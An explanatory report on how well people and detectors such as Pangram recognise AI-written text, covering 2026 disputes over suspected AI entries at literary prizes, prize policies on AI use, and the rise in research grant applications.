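A small group of people are very good at recognizing AI writing, which average results don't show. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, had freelancers judge non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Each of five rounds had 30 human articles and 30 AI ones, matched by title. In the first round, four readers who never used LLMs, or didn't use them for writing, caught 57% of the AI articles but also wrongly flagged about half of the human ones. Five readers who often used LLMs for writing and editing caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones.

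The five experts then judged four more rounds, which included articles by other models and attempts to disguise AI writing. Across all 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong once. Pangram's best setting at the time made five mistakes on the same articles, and four of those were human-written articles it labeled as AI.

| Reader | AI articles caught, all rounds | AI articles caught when the model tried to evade detection | Human articles wrongly flagged, all rounds |
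|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 97% | 90% | 7% |
| Expert 2 | 88% | 87% | 12% |
| Expert 3 | 59% | 0% | 2% |
| Expert 4 | 97% | 100% | 6% |
| Expert 5 | 93% | 93% | 1% |
| Majority of the five | 99% | 100% | 0% |

Experience alone wasn't enough, though the paper's title suggests otherwise. To find four of the five experts, Russell and colleagues tried out ten people who used LLMs frequently and had worked as editors or writers. Only four passed both a short screening test and the full first round. The study shows that some experienced people are excellent at spotting AI text and that a test can identify them. Because these experts were chosen partly on their first-round results, their scores in that round overstate their skill, but the majority vote did almost as well in later rounds, which used new articles.

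These results may not carry over to a competition in 2026. The AI articles came from models released in 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with current models and readers chosen this way. Each article was meant to be written entirely by a human or entirely by AI, whereas many competition entries mix the two. The majority vote wrongly flagged none of the 150 human articles, but with a sample of that size, the true false positive rate could still be up to about 2%.

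### Which cues they use, and whether revision removes them

Russell and colleagues asked readers to explain every verdict in writing. The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25%, originality in 24% and the style of quotations in 22%. They knew which words LLMs overused at the time, such as "testament" and "crucial", and noticed LLMs' habit of listing exactly three things. The inexperienced readers looked at similar features but drew the wrong conclusions. They treated any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of AI, and they expected LLMs to make more grammatical errors than people, although people make more.

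Having an LLM paraphrase the articles sentence by sentence did not hide these cues. The experts' correct explanations mentioned AI vocabulary more often after paraphrasing (88%, compared with 70%). For a harder test, Russell and colleagues paid the experts to list their cues, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and told OpenAI's o1-pro to write articles that would fool a reader following it. Vocabulary became a less common clue, and Expert 3, who had come to treat slang and contractions as signs of a human writer, missed all 30 AI articles. The other four experts still caught most of them. These tests did not cover revision by a skilled human writer, which is probably an entrant's best disguise.

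Lists of telltale words go out of date as models change. Plot habits may last longer, and rewording a story doesn't remove them. *StoryScope* (2026) compared AI and human fiction and found that AI stories tend to follow a single track with few loose ends, while human stories have more time jumps. Narrators explained the theme in 77% of AI stories and 52% of human ones. AI stories also named emotions directly less often (8%, compared with 29%), tending instead to describe physical sensations such as a tight chest or a cold sweat. These differences between large groups of stories are weak evidence about any single entry. For example, narrators who explain the theme are only about one and a half times as common in AI fiction as in human fiction.

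### Which writing readers prefer when they don't know the author

In a 2024 experiment, Porter and Machery tested whether readers could tell AI-written poems from human ones and which they preferred. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, readers identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty.

Readers with writing training and general readers differ in whether they prefer human or AI prose, at least until the AI is trained further. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate 50 celebrated authors in passages of up to 450 words. Three LLMs did the same from instructions and examples. Readers then compared pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which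 was which. The 28 readers with Master of Fine Arts (MFA) training preferred the human passage for quality by odds of nearly eight to one, while the 516 general readers preferred the AI passage by odds of 1.8 to one.

In a second condition, Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT separately on the complete works of 30 of the authors, at a median cost of $81 per author. The MFA-trained readers chose these AI passages for quality about 58% of the time, and the general readers about 70%. Pangram flagged only 3% of them, compared with 97% of the passages from the first condition. Fine-tuning apparently removed many of the habits, such as clichés, that expert readers had disliked.

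*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports the same reversal with 28 expert and 131 lay judges. Experts chose the human passage in 82.7% of cases before the AI model was fine-tuned and the AI passage in 62% afterwards. In later interviews, expert writers said preferring the AI passages had shaken their confidence in their own taste.

This doesn't show that a fine-tuned model would win a story prize. The task was to imitate another writer, which suits a model trained on everything that writer published, and 450 words is too short for a plot to fail. The general readers also barely agreed with each other. Their agreement on quality in the first condition was 0.08, compared with 0.41 for the MFA-trained readers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their preference for AI is an average over very different tastes, so an organiser can't infer much from it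 about how any one reader would vote.

Popular quizzes suggest the same but are weaker evidence. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* describes a test by the fantasy author Mark Lawrence, in which readers could not reliably tell which of eight stories of about 350 words were by AI, and preferred the AI ones. The New York Times ran a similar quiz in March 2026. The blogger mleddy (2026) pointed out in *AI or Humans?* that an AI had chosen the human samples it then competed against, and that not all of them were especially good.

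### What happens when readers think an AI wrote it

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University tested how a story's actual source and its stated source each affect readers. In the preprint of *Bot or not*, 1,498 adults read either a human story or an AI one. The researchers told half of them that a person had written it and half that ChatGPT had, regardless of which was true. Readers found the AI stories better and more absorbing, but they rated any story higher if they believed a person had written it. AI stories presented as human work therefore rated highest, a result that The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) also reported from the published version. Entrants who conceal their use of AI in a contest that bans it are submitting this combination.

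The largest body of evidence on labels comes from Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans, who report 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. People rated creative writing lower when they believed an AI had written it or helped write it. Ratings were 6.2% lower on average, according to Michigan Ross, Berg's business school. Much of the drop seems to come from a feeling that the work is less authentic.

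*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable penalty when 254 people read one of two short AI-written stories with a human label, an AI label or no label. The AI label lowered the average rating from 4.72 to 4.52 out of 7, or about 4%, but the sample was too small to distinguish a penalty of 4% or 6% from none, so this result is compatible with the larger one. Readers who disliked AI were less willing to recommend the story when it had an AI label, while readers who were keen on AI were not. A jury member who strongly dislikes AI could therefore impose a much larger penalty than the average.

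The label had a far greater effect on how much work readers thought had gone into the story. They guessed that it took 148 minutes to write when it was labeled as human-written and 6 minutes when it was labeled as AI-written. Readers who imagined more work also enjoyed the story more, although this is only a correlation.

People's ratings of a story may not match their behavior. Abel and Johnson had GPT-4 write a story in the style of the author Jason Brown and told half of more than 650 readers that Brown had written it. Johnson (2025) reported in *People say they prefer stories written by humans over AI-generated works* that readers who knew the story was AI-written spent as much time and money on it as the others. In a competition, though, the ratings decide the result. If suspicion has an effect anything like that of an AI label, a judge who wrongly suspects an entrant of using AI may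 mark the story down without making an accusation that the entrant could answer.

### A contest that openly accepted AI

In spring 2024 the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB) held a student story contest that accepted human, AI and hybrid entries and offered a $700 prize. Entrants described their process in a separate file, which the judges did not see until they had picked a winner. Park (2026), the head judge, describes the contest in *Creative Writing and AI*. Before reading the entries, the three judges discussed the contest largely as a match between people and machines. They wondered whether the AI stories would be clunky, and hoped for something as surprising as the famous 37th move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

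Of the 41 entries, 16 were written by humans, 4 by AI and 21 by both. All four AI entries finished in the middle of the ranking, and most stories in each group had a familiar plot, a lesson and a tidy ending. The judges were all certain that an oddly worded story about sea creatures who end up as dinner had involved a lot of AI, but a student had spent 15 to 30 hours writing it without any. "Echoes of Steel and Flesh", which read more smoothly, was generated entirely by AI in under an hour.

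The winner, "Stargazers", was a hybrid. Its author, Rachel Chang, asked Claude 3 Sonnet what a robot would find interesting about stargazing, built a plot from the answers, and drafted the story in a mixture of Chinese and English. Chang then had Claude translate the draft and elaborate some descriptions, and revised the result. Many hybrid entries took longer to write than the judges had expected, and some took longer than stories written without AI, so readers who assume that a story with an AI label took six minutes to write can be badly wrong.

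The contest alone can't support Park's conclusion that telling human from AI work is "virtually impossible". Park reports no tally of the judges' guesses, and Russell and colleagues' experts show that some people could tell the difference with models of that period. The hybrid win is not very informative either, because half the entries were hybrids and most entrants were novices. The contest does show that three literary scholars confidently made the same mistake, apparently because they took strange prose as a sign of AI. LLMs tend to write fluently, so an unusual voice or a second-language writer's English is poor evidence of AI.

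### What a jury can rely on

Judges' confidence is a poor guide to whether they can recognize AI writing. In Russell and colleagues' study, inexperienced readers wrongly flagged about half the human articles as AI-written, yet their average confidence was 4.03 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.39 for the experts. A jury that wants to rely on its own reading should first test its members on texts of known origin, including recent AI text of the kind it expects to receive.

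Even a proven expert should not decide alone. The median expert in the table wrongly flagged 6% of human articles. At that rate, one reader checking 20 finalists' stories, all written by humans, would have about a 70% chance of wrongly flagging at least one. The majority vote did far better because the experts noticed different things. One looked for stock names such as Emily and Sarah, and another looked for unnatural quotations.

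Panels like this cannot screen a large competition. The experts read 8 to 12 articles an hour at $2 each. For a prize with 7,806 entries, five readers would need roughly 3,900 hours in total and cost about $78,000, even if every entry were as short as those articles. At the rate Desai and colleagues give, Pangram's standard price for the same number of documents is about $2,900. Tiredness may also make readers less accurate. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, report that people judging news items improved over the first 15 to 20 and declined after about 30, increasingly calling items fake. This evidence is weak because about 98% of the items were AI-written and the paper's counts of participants and judgments are inconsistent. For 20 finalists of similar length, however, five readers would need only about ten hours in total.

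## What have writing and art prizes done about suspected AI entries?

In the best-known disputes of 2026, the suspicion came from readers, bloggers or journalists rather than the jury. They ran a text through an AI detector and published the score, usually after the organiser had announced a winner. The organiser then had to investigate a choice it had already praised in public, with both its own reputation and the writer's at stake.

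### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

The Commonwealth Foundation's prize for unpublished stories is free to enter, and the judges don't see the authors' names. It received 7,806 entries in 2026. In May the foundation announced five regional winners, and the literary magazine Granta published their stories online. The Caribbean winner was "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir, a writer from Trinidad.

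On 18 May the writer Nabeel Qureshi posted on X that ChatGPT had written the story, citing its many "Not X, not Y, but Z" sentences. Another user ran it through Pangram, which rated it 100% AI-generated, according to Pangram's *AI is writing prize winning fiction*. Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies AI, also suspected the story and got the same result, according to The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize*.

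Accounts differ on how many winners Pangram flagged. *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (Kejera, 2026) reports three writers among all the winning stories since 2012. Pangram itself reports four, including three of the five regional winners from 2026 and one from 2025. It rated the other two 2026 winners as fully human. The 2025 story was "Descend" by Chanel Sutherland of Montreal, which had won the overall prize nearly a year earlier. Its score of 88% is the share of the story's segments that Pangram classified as AI, not the probability that Sutherland used AI. Sutherland told the Globe and Mail that she wrote the story herself, and her publisher stood by her.

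Nazir also denies using AI. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* cites an interview in which he said chronic health conditions prevent him from typing at a desk for long, so he dictates his work and does little editing at the keyboard. On LinkedIn, he argued that detectors are "completely unreliable" on highly polished human prose. As a general claim, this goes too far, since Pangram rarely flagged human prose in tests, but a low average error rate doesn't prove that any particular flag is right.

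The foundation refused to run a detector. Its director-general explained on 19 May that giving unpublished work to an AI checker would raise concerns about consent and ownership (Farook, 2026, *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*). Farook added that all the shortlisted writers had stated that they used no AI, and that until a reliable tool existed, the prize "must operate on the principle of trust". The objection about consent is strong for the thousands of unpublished entries, but much weaker for the five winning stories, which were already on Granta's website and which strangers had already run through detectors.

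Criticism continued, and the foundation spent a month on a review. It talked in detail with all five regional winners about how they worked, examined drafts, time-stamped documents and notes, and consulted the judges. On 22 June, Farook (2026), in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*, announced that the foundation was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories". The foundation still had not used AI tools, which it described as useful indicators but not conclusive evidence on their own. The statement did not describe what any story's drafts contained, so outsiders had to take the conclusion on trust too. On 30 June the foundation named Nazir the overall winner.

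Granta had meanwhile run its own check by asking Claude about the story, and the response was that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". Granta's publisher, Sigrid Rausing, was less certain and said that "perhaps we never will know". The magazine then ended its partnership with the prize, which dated from 2012. Brittle Paper (2026) read the withdrawal as a sign that clearance by the awarding body does not restore confidence elsewhere. This is hard to judge, because the foundation's announcement of the clearance already acknowledged Granta's decision. Granta also had a reason that didn't depend on who wrote the story. *Story award rejects claim winner used AI, despite mounting evidence* (Lovelace) reported that Granta's editors had copy-edited the winning stories but had no say in choosing them. The magazine decided to enter no more partnerships without editorial control.

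### The Caine Prize

Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza of Zimbabwe won the 2026 Caine Prize for African Writing with "The Blue Fighter", a story about a father whose passion for exotic fish worsens his family's money troubles. Days later, The Atlantic published an article by Vauhini Vara headlined "Yet Another Literary Prizewinner Seems to Be AI". The AI detector Pangram had flagged the whole story except an excerpt from another author's poem, according to *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026). Vara also cited the story's style, writing that the narrator had the personality of a chatbot. Kundizeza replied that the story was entirely his own work and drew on his family's life during Zimbabwe's economic turmoil.

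The Atlantic defended the article in a reply to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026), pointing out that Pangram had rated all 25 previous winning stories as 100% human. Those stories are the same kind of writing, and most predate ChatGPT, so the result suggests that Pangram does not routinely mistake African literary fiction for AI. However, zero flags in 25 stories is still compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 11%.

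The Caine Prize opened a review on 11 October and published the result on its *Press* page a month later. Its interim director led the review, which included interviews with Kundizeza, the judges and The Shallow Tales Review, the magazine that first published the story. An independent digital forensics investigator analysed the file history stored in the metadata of Kundizeza's drafts. Kundizeza had written four Word drafts before the final submission, with up to 27 hours of writing and editing between April and June 2025. In that period he also communicated a good deal with the poet who inspired the story. The review found no evidence that AI had produced the story, and the trustees let the award stand.

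The Caine Prize gave the public more information than the Commonwealth Foundation had. It reported the number of drafts, the dates and the hours, and brought in an outside specialist, but it published the specialist's conclusions without the underlying analysis. Hours of editing are also easier to establish than authorship. Word can record how long a file was open, but somebody retyping a chatbot's answer would also keep it open. The interviews and the communication with the poet matter because they can show how a story took shape, which would be harder to fake afterwards.

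Kundizeza told NPR that the outcome was a relief and a "small measure of vindication". He said some people still trusted the Pangram score, and that anyone who argues against a detector comes across as "anti-tech".

### The Prix Goncourt

In September 2026 the Académie Goncourt removed a debut novel, *C'était ça ou mourir* by the Haitian-Canadian author Thélyson Orélien, from the longlist for France's best-known literary prize. Glorieux (2026) reported in *Quebec author dropped from Goncourt amid AI, plagiarism allegations* that the academy cited several analyses by researchers and journalists that pointed to AI use. The academy was also responding to plagiarism allegations about his earlier work, so the case doesn't show whether it would have acted on the AI allegations alone. An organiser may also need less evidence to drop a book from a longlist than to take back a prize.

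Orélien denied using AI to write the novel. He said he had used it for research, and admitted plagiarism in earlier work, according to Dancey-Downs's *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*. In October his Quebec publisher, Boréal, cut ties with him. An external review had reportedly found signs of AI in the metadata of his working documents, but the publisher still did not know how much AI he had used, according to Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature*, a running list of such cases. File metadata, which had helped to clear Kundizeza, counted against Orélien. But signs of AI in a working file don't by themselves show whether he used it for research or to generate prose, which is what he and his accusers disagree about.

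### The CBC Literary Prizes

Two winners of prizes run by CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, came under suspicion next. Larah Luna had won the 2026 short story prize in May for "A Season of Crows", and Adam Keith Johnston won the poetry prize on 26 November for "The Hydrangea". The following day a newsletter called the Discordia Review, acting on a reader's tip, reported that Pangram had rated both works 100% AI-generated. David Gaertner, a literature professor at the University of British Columbia, notes in Trace & Address' *Defending the Human* (2026) that the newsletter called its own evidence "circumstantial". Originality.ai then published scores of 97% for the story and 88% for the poem, and also warned that scores are not proof. Gaertner observes that people shared the percentages without the warnings.

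Both writers deny using AI. Luna said the story came from grief for her mother, who had encouraged her to write. Johnston said the poem came from chapters of an autobiography about grieving for his mother, which he had cut down into verse.

Originality.ai's chief executive said that Luna's story was the only one its detector flagged among 35 CBC short stories, according to CityNews Vancouver's *CBC literary prize dispute sparks another debate over AI allegations* (2026). The flag adds little evidence that the story was AI-written, because at the error rate Epoch AI found for the detector on published short stories, it would wrongly flag three or four of the 35. Pangram's flags are stronger evidence, given its record in tests, but those tests used mostly prose, so its error rate on poems is less certain.

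By 4 December CBC had not said whether it was reviewing the two entries. A spokesperson pointed to its rules, which bar AI-generated text, and to the waiver in which finalists confirm they used no AI tools to create their entries. At least five established Canadian writers read each shortlisted work. Gaertner complains that CBC has told finalists what they must declare but not what would count as proof of human authorship. Without such a standard, Johnston could offer only his account of a bereavement, and Gaertner said people were asking him "to put his private life on display".

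### Awards that organisers withdrew

Organisers have acted more firmly when somebody admitted to using AI or when they confirmed its use themselves. In 2025 a web novel, *Modest Skill "Tidying Up" Is the Strongest!*, won both the grand prize and the readers' prize in a fantasy contest run by the Japanese publisher AlphaPolis. The author said that generative AI had produced a large majority of it. According to Yu, AlphaPolis cancelled the printed edition and a planned manga adaptation and changed its rules. Yu found no confirmation that it had formally revoked the two awards.

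Writers who admit using AI sometimes keep their prizes. Rie Kudan won the Akutagawa Prize, one of Japan's most prestigious, for *Sympathy Tower Tokyo* in 2024, and kept it after admitting to using ChatGPT. Kudan had consulted ChatGPT's output for the replies of an AI that speaks in the novel. Kudan first guessed that about 5% of the novel involved ChatGPT, then reduced the estimate to about one page in 143. The gap between the two estimates suggests that even a candid author may find it hard to estimate AI use afterwards.

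The organisers of a 2024 poetry competition for migrant writers in Singapore announced eight winners, then withdrew the whole list after concluding that AI had generated three of the poems. Yu reports that their review relied partly on AI detectors from Scribbr and QuillBot. The withdrawal also penalised the five winners whom nobody had accused, at least until the organisers could settle a new list.

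In July 2026, two Chinese competitions withdrew awards within two days of each other (Li, 2026, *AI entries stripped of contest prizes as organizers improve screening*). In Dongguan, people online noticed that the characters in a calligraphy work that had won second prize were unusually uniform in size and style, and that every punctuation mark was identical, which is hard to achieve with a brush. The organisers said they had confirmed that AI had made the work, and removed it from the list of winners. In Hohhot, the winning photograph showed three sanitation workers resting on a bench. Viewers pointed to garbled lettering on the uniforms, awkward hands and similar faces. The local arts federation investigated, found that AI had generated the image, cancelled the award and suspended the whole event.

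These visual cases were easier to resolve than the literary ones. Investigators can check whether somebody stood in a particular place with a camera, and the camera leaves an original file. LCE Group's *AI Policy v1* (2026), written for a photography competition, lets organisers disqualify an image that they consider "Likely AI-Generated" and withdraw its awards. An entrant who appeals can submit original capture files or a record of the editing. LCE Group accepts that certainty is not always possible, but the decision after an appeal is final. A short story has no equivalent of the original capture file, because a writer can type a draft in any order, dictate it or copy it from somewhere else.

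### Whom the accusations fall on

NPR reported on 5 December that all the authors accused in the year's literary scandals were nonwhite. Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, told NPR, "I'm not afraid to come out and say it is racism." The concern is partly about whether detectors are biased against some writers' English and partly about who decides which texts to test.

The evidence on whether Pangram's software is biased against some kinds of English is fairly reassuring. NPR notes that the 2023 finding of bias against second-language writers predates Pangram, and that most studies of Pangram have found no false positives on non-native English. Pangram also scanned the Commonwealth winners and reported signs of AI only in stories from 2025 and 2026, though the prize has honoured writers from the same five regions since 2012. A detector biased against Caribbean or African styles of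 English should have flagged some of the earlier winners too. However, Pangram ran this scan itself, and the evidence does not settle any of the disputed cases.

The choice of texts is harder to defend. Outsiders picked the stories to test, and they had no obligation to test all prizes in the same way. The Caine Prize accepts only African writers, and most Commonwealth countries are in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean and the Pacific, so accusations that start from these prizes will fall mainly on nonwhite writers, even if the detector is unbiased. The scrutiny is unequal if winners of other prizes aren't tested. Scanning the winning entries of many prizes with the same detector and publishing every result would show whether these writers are flagged at a higher rate or only tested more often.

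Accusations based on style also risk mistaking human writing for a machine's. Lina Abushouk, in an essay quoted by Global Voices, argues that the conventions of "authentic" postcolonial prose were already so fixed that an LLM could reproduce them convincingly. If she is right, human writers who learned what juries reward and models that learned from published fiction could independently produce similar sentences. Global Voices counted about 28 dashes in the 3,385 words of Nazir's story and asked who decides how many are too many. LitHub's *Everyone is an AI Cop Now* complains that words and sentence structures the essayist grew up with now count as signs of a machine. The essay still holds that it should matter if the story was AI-generated, and calls on the prize's administrators to adopt a policy on AI.

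### The rules that prizes have adopted

Several organisers have written policies on AI use since the disputes began, and others already had them. These policies range from a complete ban to a requirement that entrants use AI.

| Organiser | Position on AI | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Caine Prize, 2027 | Bars AI-generated text, even if a person has edited it | Declarations from publishers for every story and from all shortlisted writers |
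| CBC Literary Prizes | Bars AI-generated text | A signed waiver from finalists |
| Giller Prize and Writers' Trust, Canada | Bar AI-written books | Largely rely on publishers to check |
| Brooklyn Caribbean Literary Festival story contest | Bars LLM tools for generating, editing, revising or summarising | Entries made without such tools |
| United Arab Emirates University arts award | Accepts AI only as support | Disclosure at every stage, and clarification if judges ask |
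| Hoshi Award, Japan | Accepts AI | Disclosure |
| Prix Pascal, France | Requires AI | The prompts and the process |

The Caine Prize has changed the most. Besides the two declarations, it will give judges guidance on how to assess and raise concerns about AI, and it has promised to publish a process for reviewing future complaints. These steps partly meet Gaertner's demand that organisers spell out what evidence a writer can offer, who weighs it and who decides when the matter is closed. Entangled Text reports that the prize will also need the writer's consent before it runs a detector on a story. That rule binds only the prize, and anyone else can still paste a published story into a detector. "The Blue Fighter" had already appeared in a magazine when The Atlantic cited its Pangram score.

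Declarations alone would not have prevented the 2026 disputes. The Commonwealth's shortlisted writers had all stated that they used no AI, and CBC's finalists had to sign a waiver. A declaration can make the rule clear in advance and give the organiser grounds to act if it later finds that a writer broke it. D&AD, which runs design and advertising awards, has tried to make a specific person responsible for each declaration. From the 2027 awards, its *Integrity policy* requires a senior representative of each entering company to sign a card confirming that the entry is accurate and fully discloses any AI use.

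Canada's largest book prizes have left it to publishers to judge whether authors used AI. Elana Rabinovitch, who runs the Giller Prize, argues that publishers can judge this better than a prize can because they work closely with their authors, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada's literary awards say publishers are in best position* (2026). An editor who has seen several drafts knows more than a juror who sees only the finished book. But Boréal published Orélien's novel and let it go forward to prizes before commissioning the review that led it to drop him. Contests for unpublished work, such as the Commonwealth prize, can't rely on publishers because no editor has worked on the stories. The Canada Council for the Arts, which administers the Governor General's Literary Awards, was still writing its policy in September and hoped to have it in place for the next round.

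### Contests that accept or require AI

The Hoshi Award, a Japanese short-story prize sponsored by the newspaper Nikkei, allows AI and asks entrants to disclose it. In the thirteenth round, with results released in 2026, the organisers counted 491 of 2,107 entries (23%) as partly AI-made. Three of the four winners in the general division had used AI at some stage, according to Yu.

If AI use had no connection with winning, the chance of at least three of the four winners coming from the AI-assisted 23% of entries would be about 4%. That hints at an advantage for entrants who used AI, but the evidence is weak because there were only four winners, and the organisers may have questioned them more closely than other entrants. The entries counted as AI-assisted also used AI in very different ways. In the grand prize winner, "Genome Tower", AI apparently supplied only the name of a fictional disease.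 Rino Takinouchi, who won a lesser award for "Erinnerung", started with material from ChatGPT, then corrected its confused pronouns and broken logic, changed the title and ending, and added new content.

Disclosure therefore showed the Hoshi Award's organisers what share of entrants say they used AI, a figure almost no other organiser has, but not how much AI wrote. The figure probably doesn't carry over to prizes that ban AI, because a ban should deter some people from using it and gives those who do a reason to keep quiet. Even a disclosed case can be unclear. The organisers classified a 2025 winner, "The Last Painter", as AI-assisted without saying how, and a fellow finalist recalled its author, Toh Katagiri, telling the group that every sentence was his own.

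Some contests are only for work made with AI. The Prix Pascal asks entrants to submit their prompts and describe their process along with the novel. Dancey-Downs points out that this is a reversal, because the documents have to prove that a machine did the writing. A finished text can't prove whether a person or a model wrote it, so organisers that want AI work also need evidence of the process. In *Second edition of $1m AI Film Award opens for entries*, Gajitos (2026) reports that a prize for films made with AI tools has returned for a second year in Dubai, so such contests can attract substantial funding.

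Separate contests suit people who want to be known for working with AI. A Beijing photographer told Li's newspaper that AI images can have artistic value, but that judges should assess them under separate rules when a competition is meant to reward human craft. Separate contests do little to stop people from hiding their use of AI, since someone who wants credit for human work has no reason to enter an AI category.

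### What the disputes can show

These disputes don't show how accurate AI detectors are, because the truth about the texts rarely comes out. The Commonwealth Foundation and the Caine Prize cleared their winners on the basis of drafts and interviews that the public has not seen. If every clearance was right, Pangram wrongly flagged three in five of the 2026 Commonwealth winners, compared with about one in 10,000 texts in tests on ordinary prose. If every flag was right, two month-long reviews failed. Nobody outside the prizes has the material to choose between these readings. A detector can also respond to AI editing of a story that a person wrote, so a flag and a finding that AI did not "write" the story can both be right.

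News coverage also gives a skewed sample. It leaves out winners who used AI but whom no detector flagged, and ordinary entrants whom a detector wrongly flagged and an organiser quietly dropped. Calculating an error rate would require counts of both groups.

The cases are better evidence of how organisers decide. The two organisers that examined drafts and interviewed the writers overrode the detector's result. AlphaPolis acted after the author's account, and the Chinese organisers acted on works with visible faults. The Académie Goncourt acted on other people's analyses, when it had no award to take back. Only the Singapore competition is known to have relied on its own detector, but most of the literary disputes began with a detector score that someone else published.

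## What has AI-written text changed in research grant competitions?

Research funders worry more about the number of applications they receive than about any single suspicious one. Applications have risen steeply since 2022, and American proposals with more signs of LLM use tend to be more similar to work the same agency recently funded. It is harder to establish how much of either change AI caused.

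### The rise in applications

Geraint Rees of University College London and James Wilsdon, who directs the Research on Research Institute (RoRI), collected figures from 12 funders on hundreds of thousands of applications. Applications rose by 17% between 2022 and 2024, and by 57% between 2022 and 2025, according to RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* The rise ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowships.

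Wilsdon argues that generative AI probably accounts for a significant part of the increases, because they began soon after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The timing supports this only weakly, since most of the growth came in 2025, when applications rose from 17% to 57% above the 2022 level. That is an increase of about 34% in one year, roughly twice the growth of the two previous years together. AI could still be the cause, since the models improved and researchers may have taken time to adopt them. But research funding was also in upheaval in 2025, especially in the United States. Rees and Wilsdon wrote in Nature that it was "not yet possible to pinpoint exactly" whether AI use explained the changes, as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026).

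AI alone also can't easily explain why growth varied so much between schemes. Applicants to the British Academy could use the same chatbots as applicants for Marie Curie fellowships, yet one scheme grew ten times as much as the other. Much of the difference must come from things particular to each scheme, though some fields may have taken up AI faster.

### Other explanations for the rise

The Marie Curie fellowships had the largest increase, but many things besides AI also changed for them. The 2022 figure below is calculated from RoRI's 142%.

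| Call | Applications | Change on previous year | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 7,050 | | |
| 2023 | 8,039 | +14% | |
| 2024 | 10,360 | +29% | The UK became a full participant, and the budget rose by 60% |
| 2025 | 17,066 | +65% | US science cuts, and an EU campaign to recruit researchers from abroad |
| 2026 | 21,627 | +27% | The budget fell slightly |

The European Commission's *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2024 receives record number of 10,360 proposals* (2024) reports the UK's return and the larger budget. The UK's return can't explain most of the growth. British proposals made up 21% of the 2025 total, according to UKRO's *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2025 receives record number of 17,058 proposals* (2025). Without them, the total would still be about 13,500, or 91% more than the total for 2022.

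Recruitment from abroad is a stronger rival explanation. Science|Business' *Success rates for Marie Skłodowska-Curie Actions are set to dip below 10%* called it the likely reason for the 2025 jump, but said nobody could be sure. About half of that year's applicants were based outside the EU, according to the European Commission's *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2025 receives record number of 17,066 proposals* (2025). The other half, around 8,500 people, still outnumbered all the applicants of 2022, so applications from inside the EU must have grown by at least a fifth since then. The increase would be that small only if every applicant in 2022 was based in the EU, in which case applicants from outside would account for 85% of the total growth.

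The two explanations can also work together, because a recruitment campaign gives a researcher in Boston a reason to apply and an LLM makes applying less work. The European Commission's *MSCA Postdoctoral Fellowships 2026 receives record number of 21,627 applications* (2026) does not mention AI. In it, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, credits Europe's appeal to global talent, as one would expect from the body running the campaign.

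The newest figures from the European Research Council (ERC), which funds investigators' own projects in any field, are even harder to attribute to AI. Applications for its Starting Grants rose by 60.4% to 7,710 in October 2026, after increases of 22% and 13% in the previous two calls, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026). But the ERC had just opened the scheme to researchers up to ten years past their PhD. The previous window ran from two to seven years (Research POP, *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%*, 2026). Doubling the length of the window could explain the 60% rise even if AI had no effect.

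The ERC's other schemes make a better comparison, because the new eligibility windows apply only to Starting and Consolidator Grants. Applications for Advanced Grants, which fund established researchers, rose by 37% between 2024 and 2026. Applications for Synergy Grants, which fund small groups, rose by 34% in 2026 alone. Something besides the new windows is therefore increasing demand, and AI is a plausible part of it.

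The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research, has the most direct evidence that AI is increasing the number of applications. NIH (2025) reported that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 distinct applications in a single round. But it also reported that relatively few investigators averaged more than six applications a year, so such cases can't explain a large rise across a whole funding system.

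### What more applications do to the competition

The extra proposals don't seem to be mostly bad. Times Higher Education reported from Rees and Wilsdon's analysis that 5% of applications fell below the quality threshold for further consideration in 2025, compared with 20% in 2018. Part of that improvement may predate ChatGPT, since the comparison starts in 2018. NLnet, however, saw a surge of weak proposals. The effect may depend on who is applying, because an LLM can help a good researcher present an idea properly and can also help somebody with no idea produce something that looks like a proposal.

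Rees calls the first effect "quality compression" in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026). The worst proposals get better and the best stay as they were, so reviewers have less evidence for telling an excellent idea from an adequate one. The worry is reasonable, but a higher pass rate alone doesn't show that reviewers have got worse at picking the best proposals.

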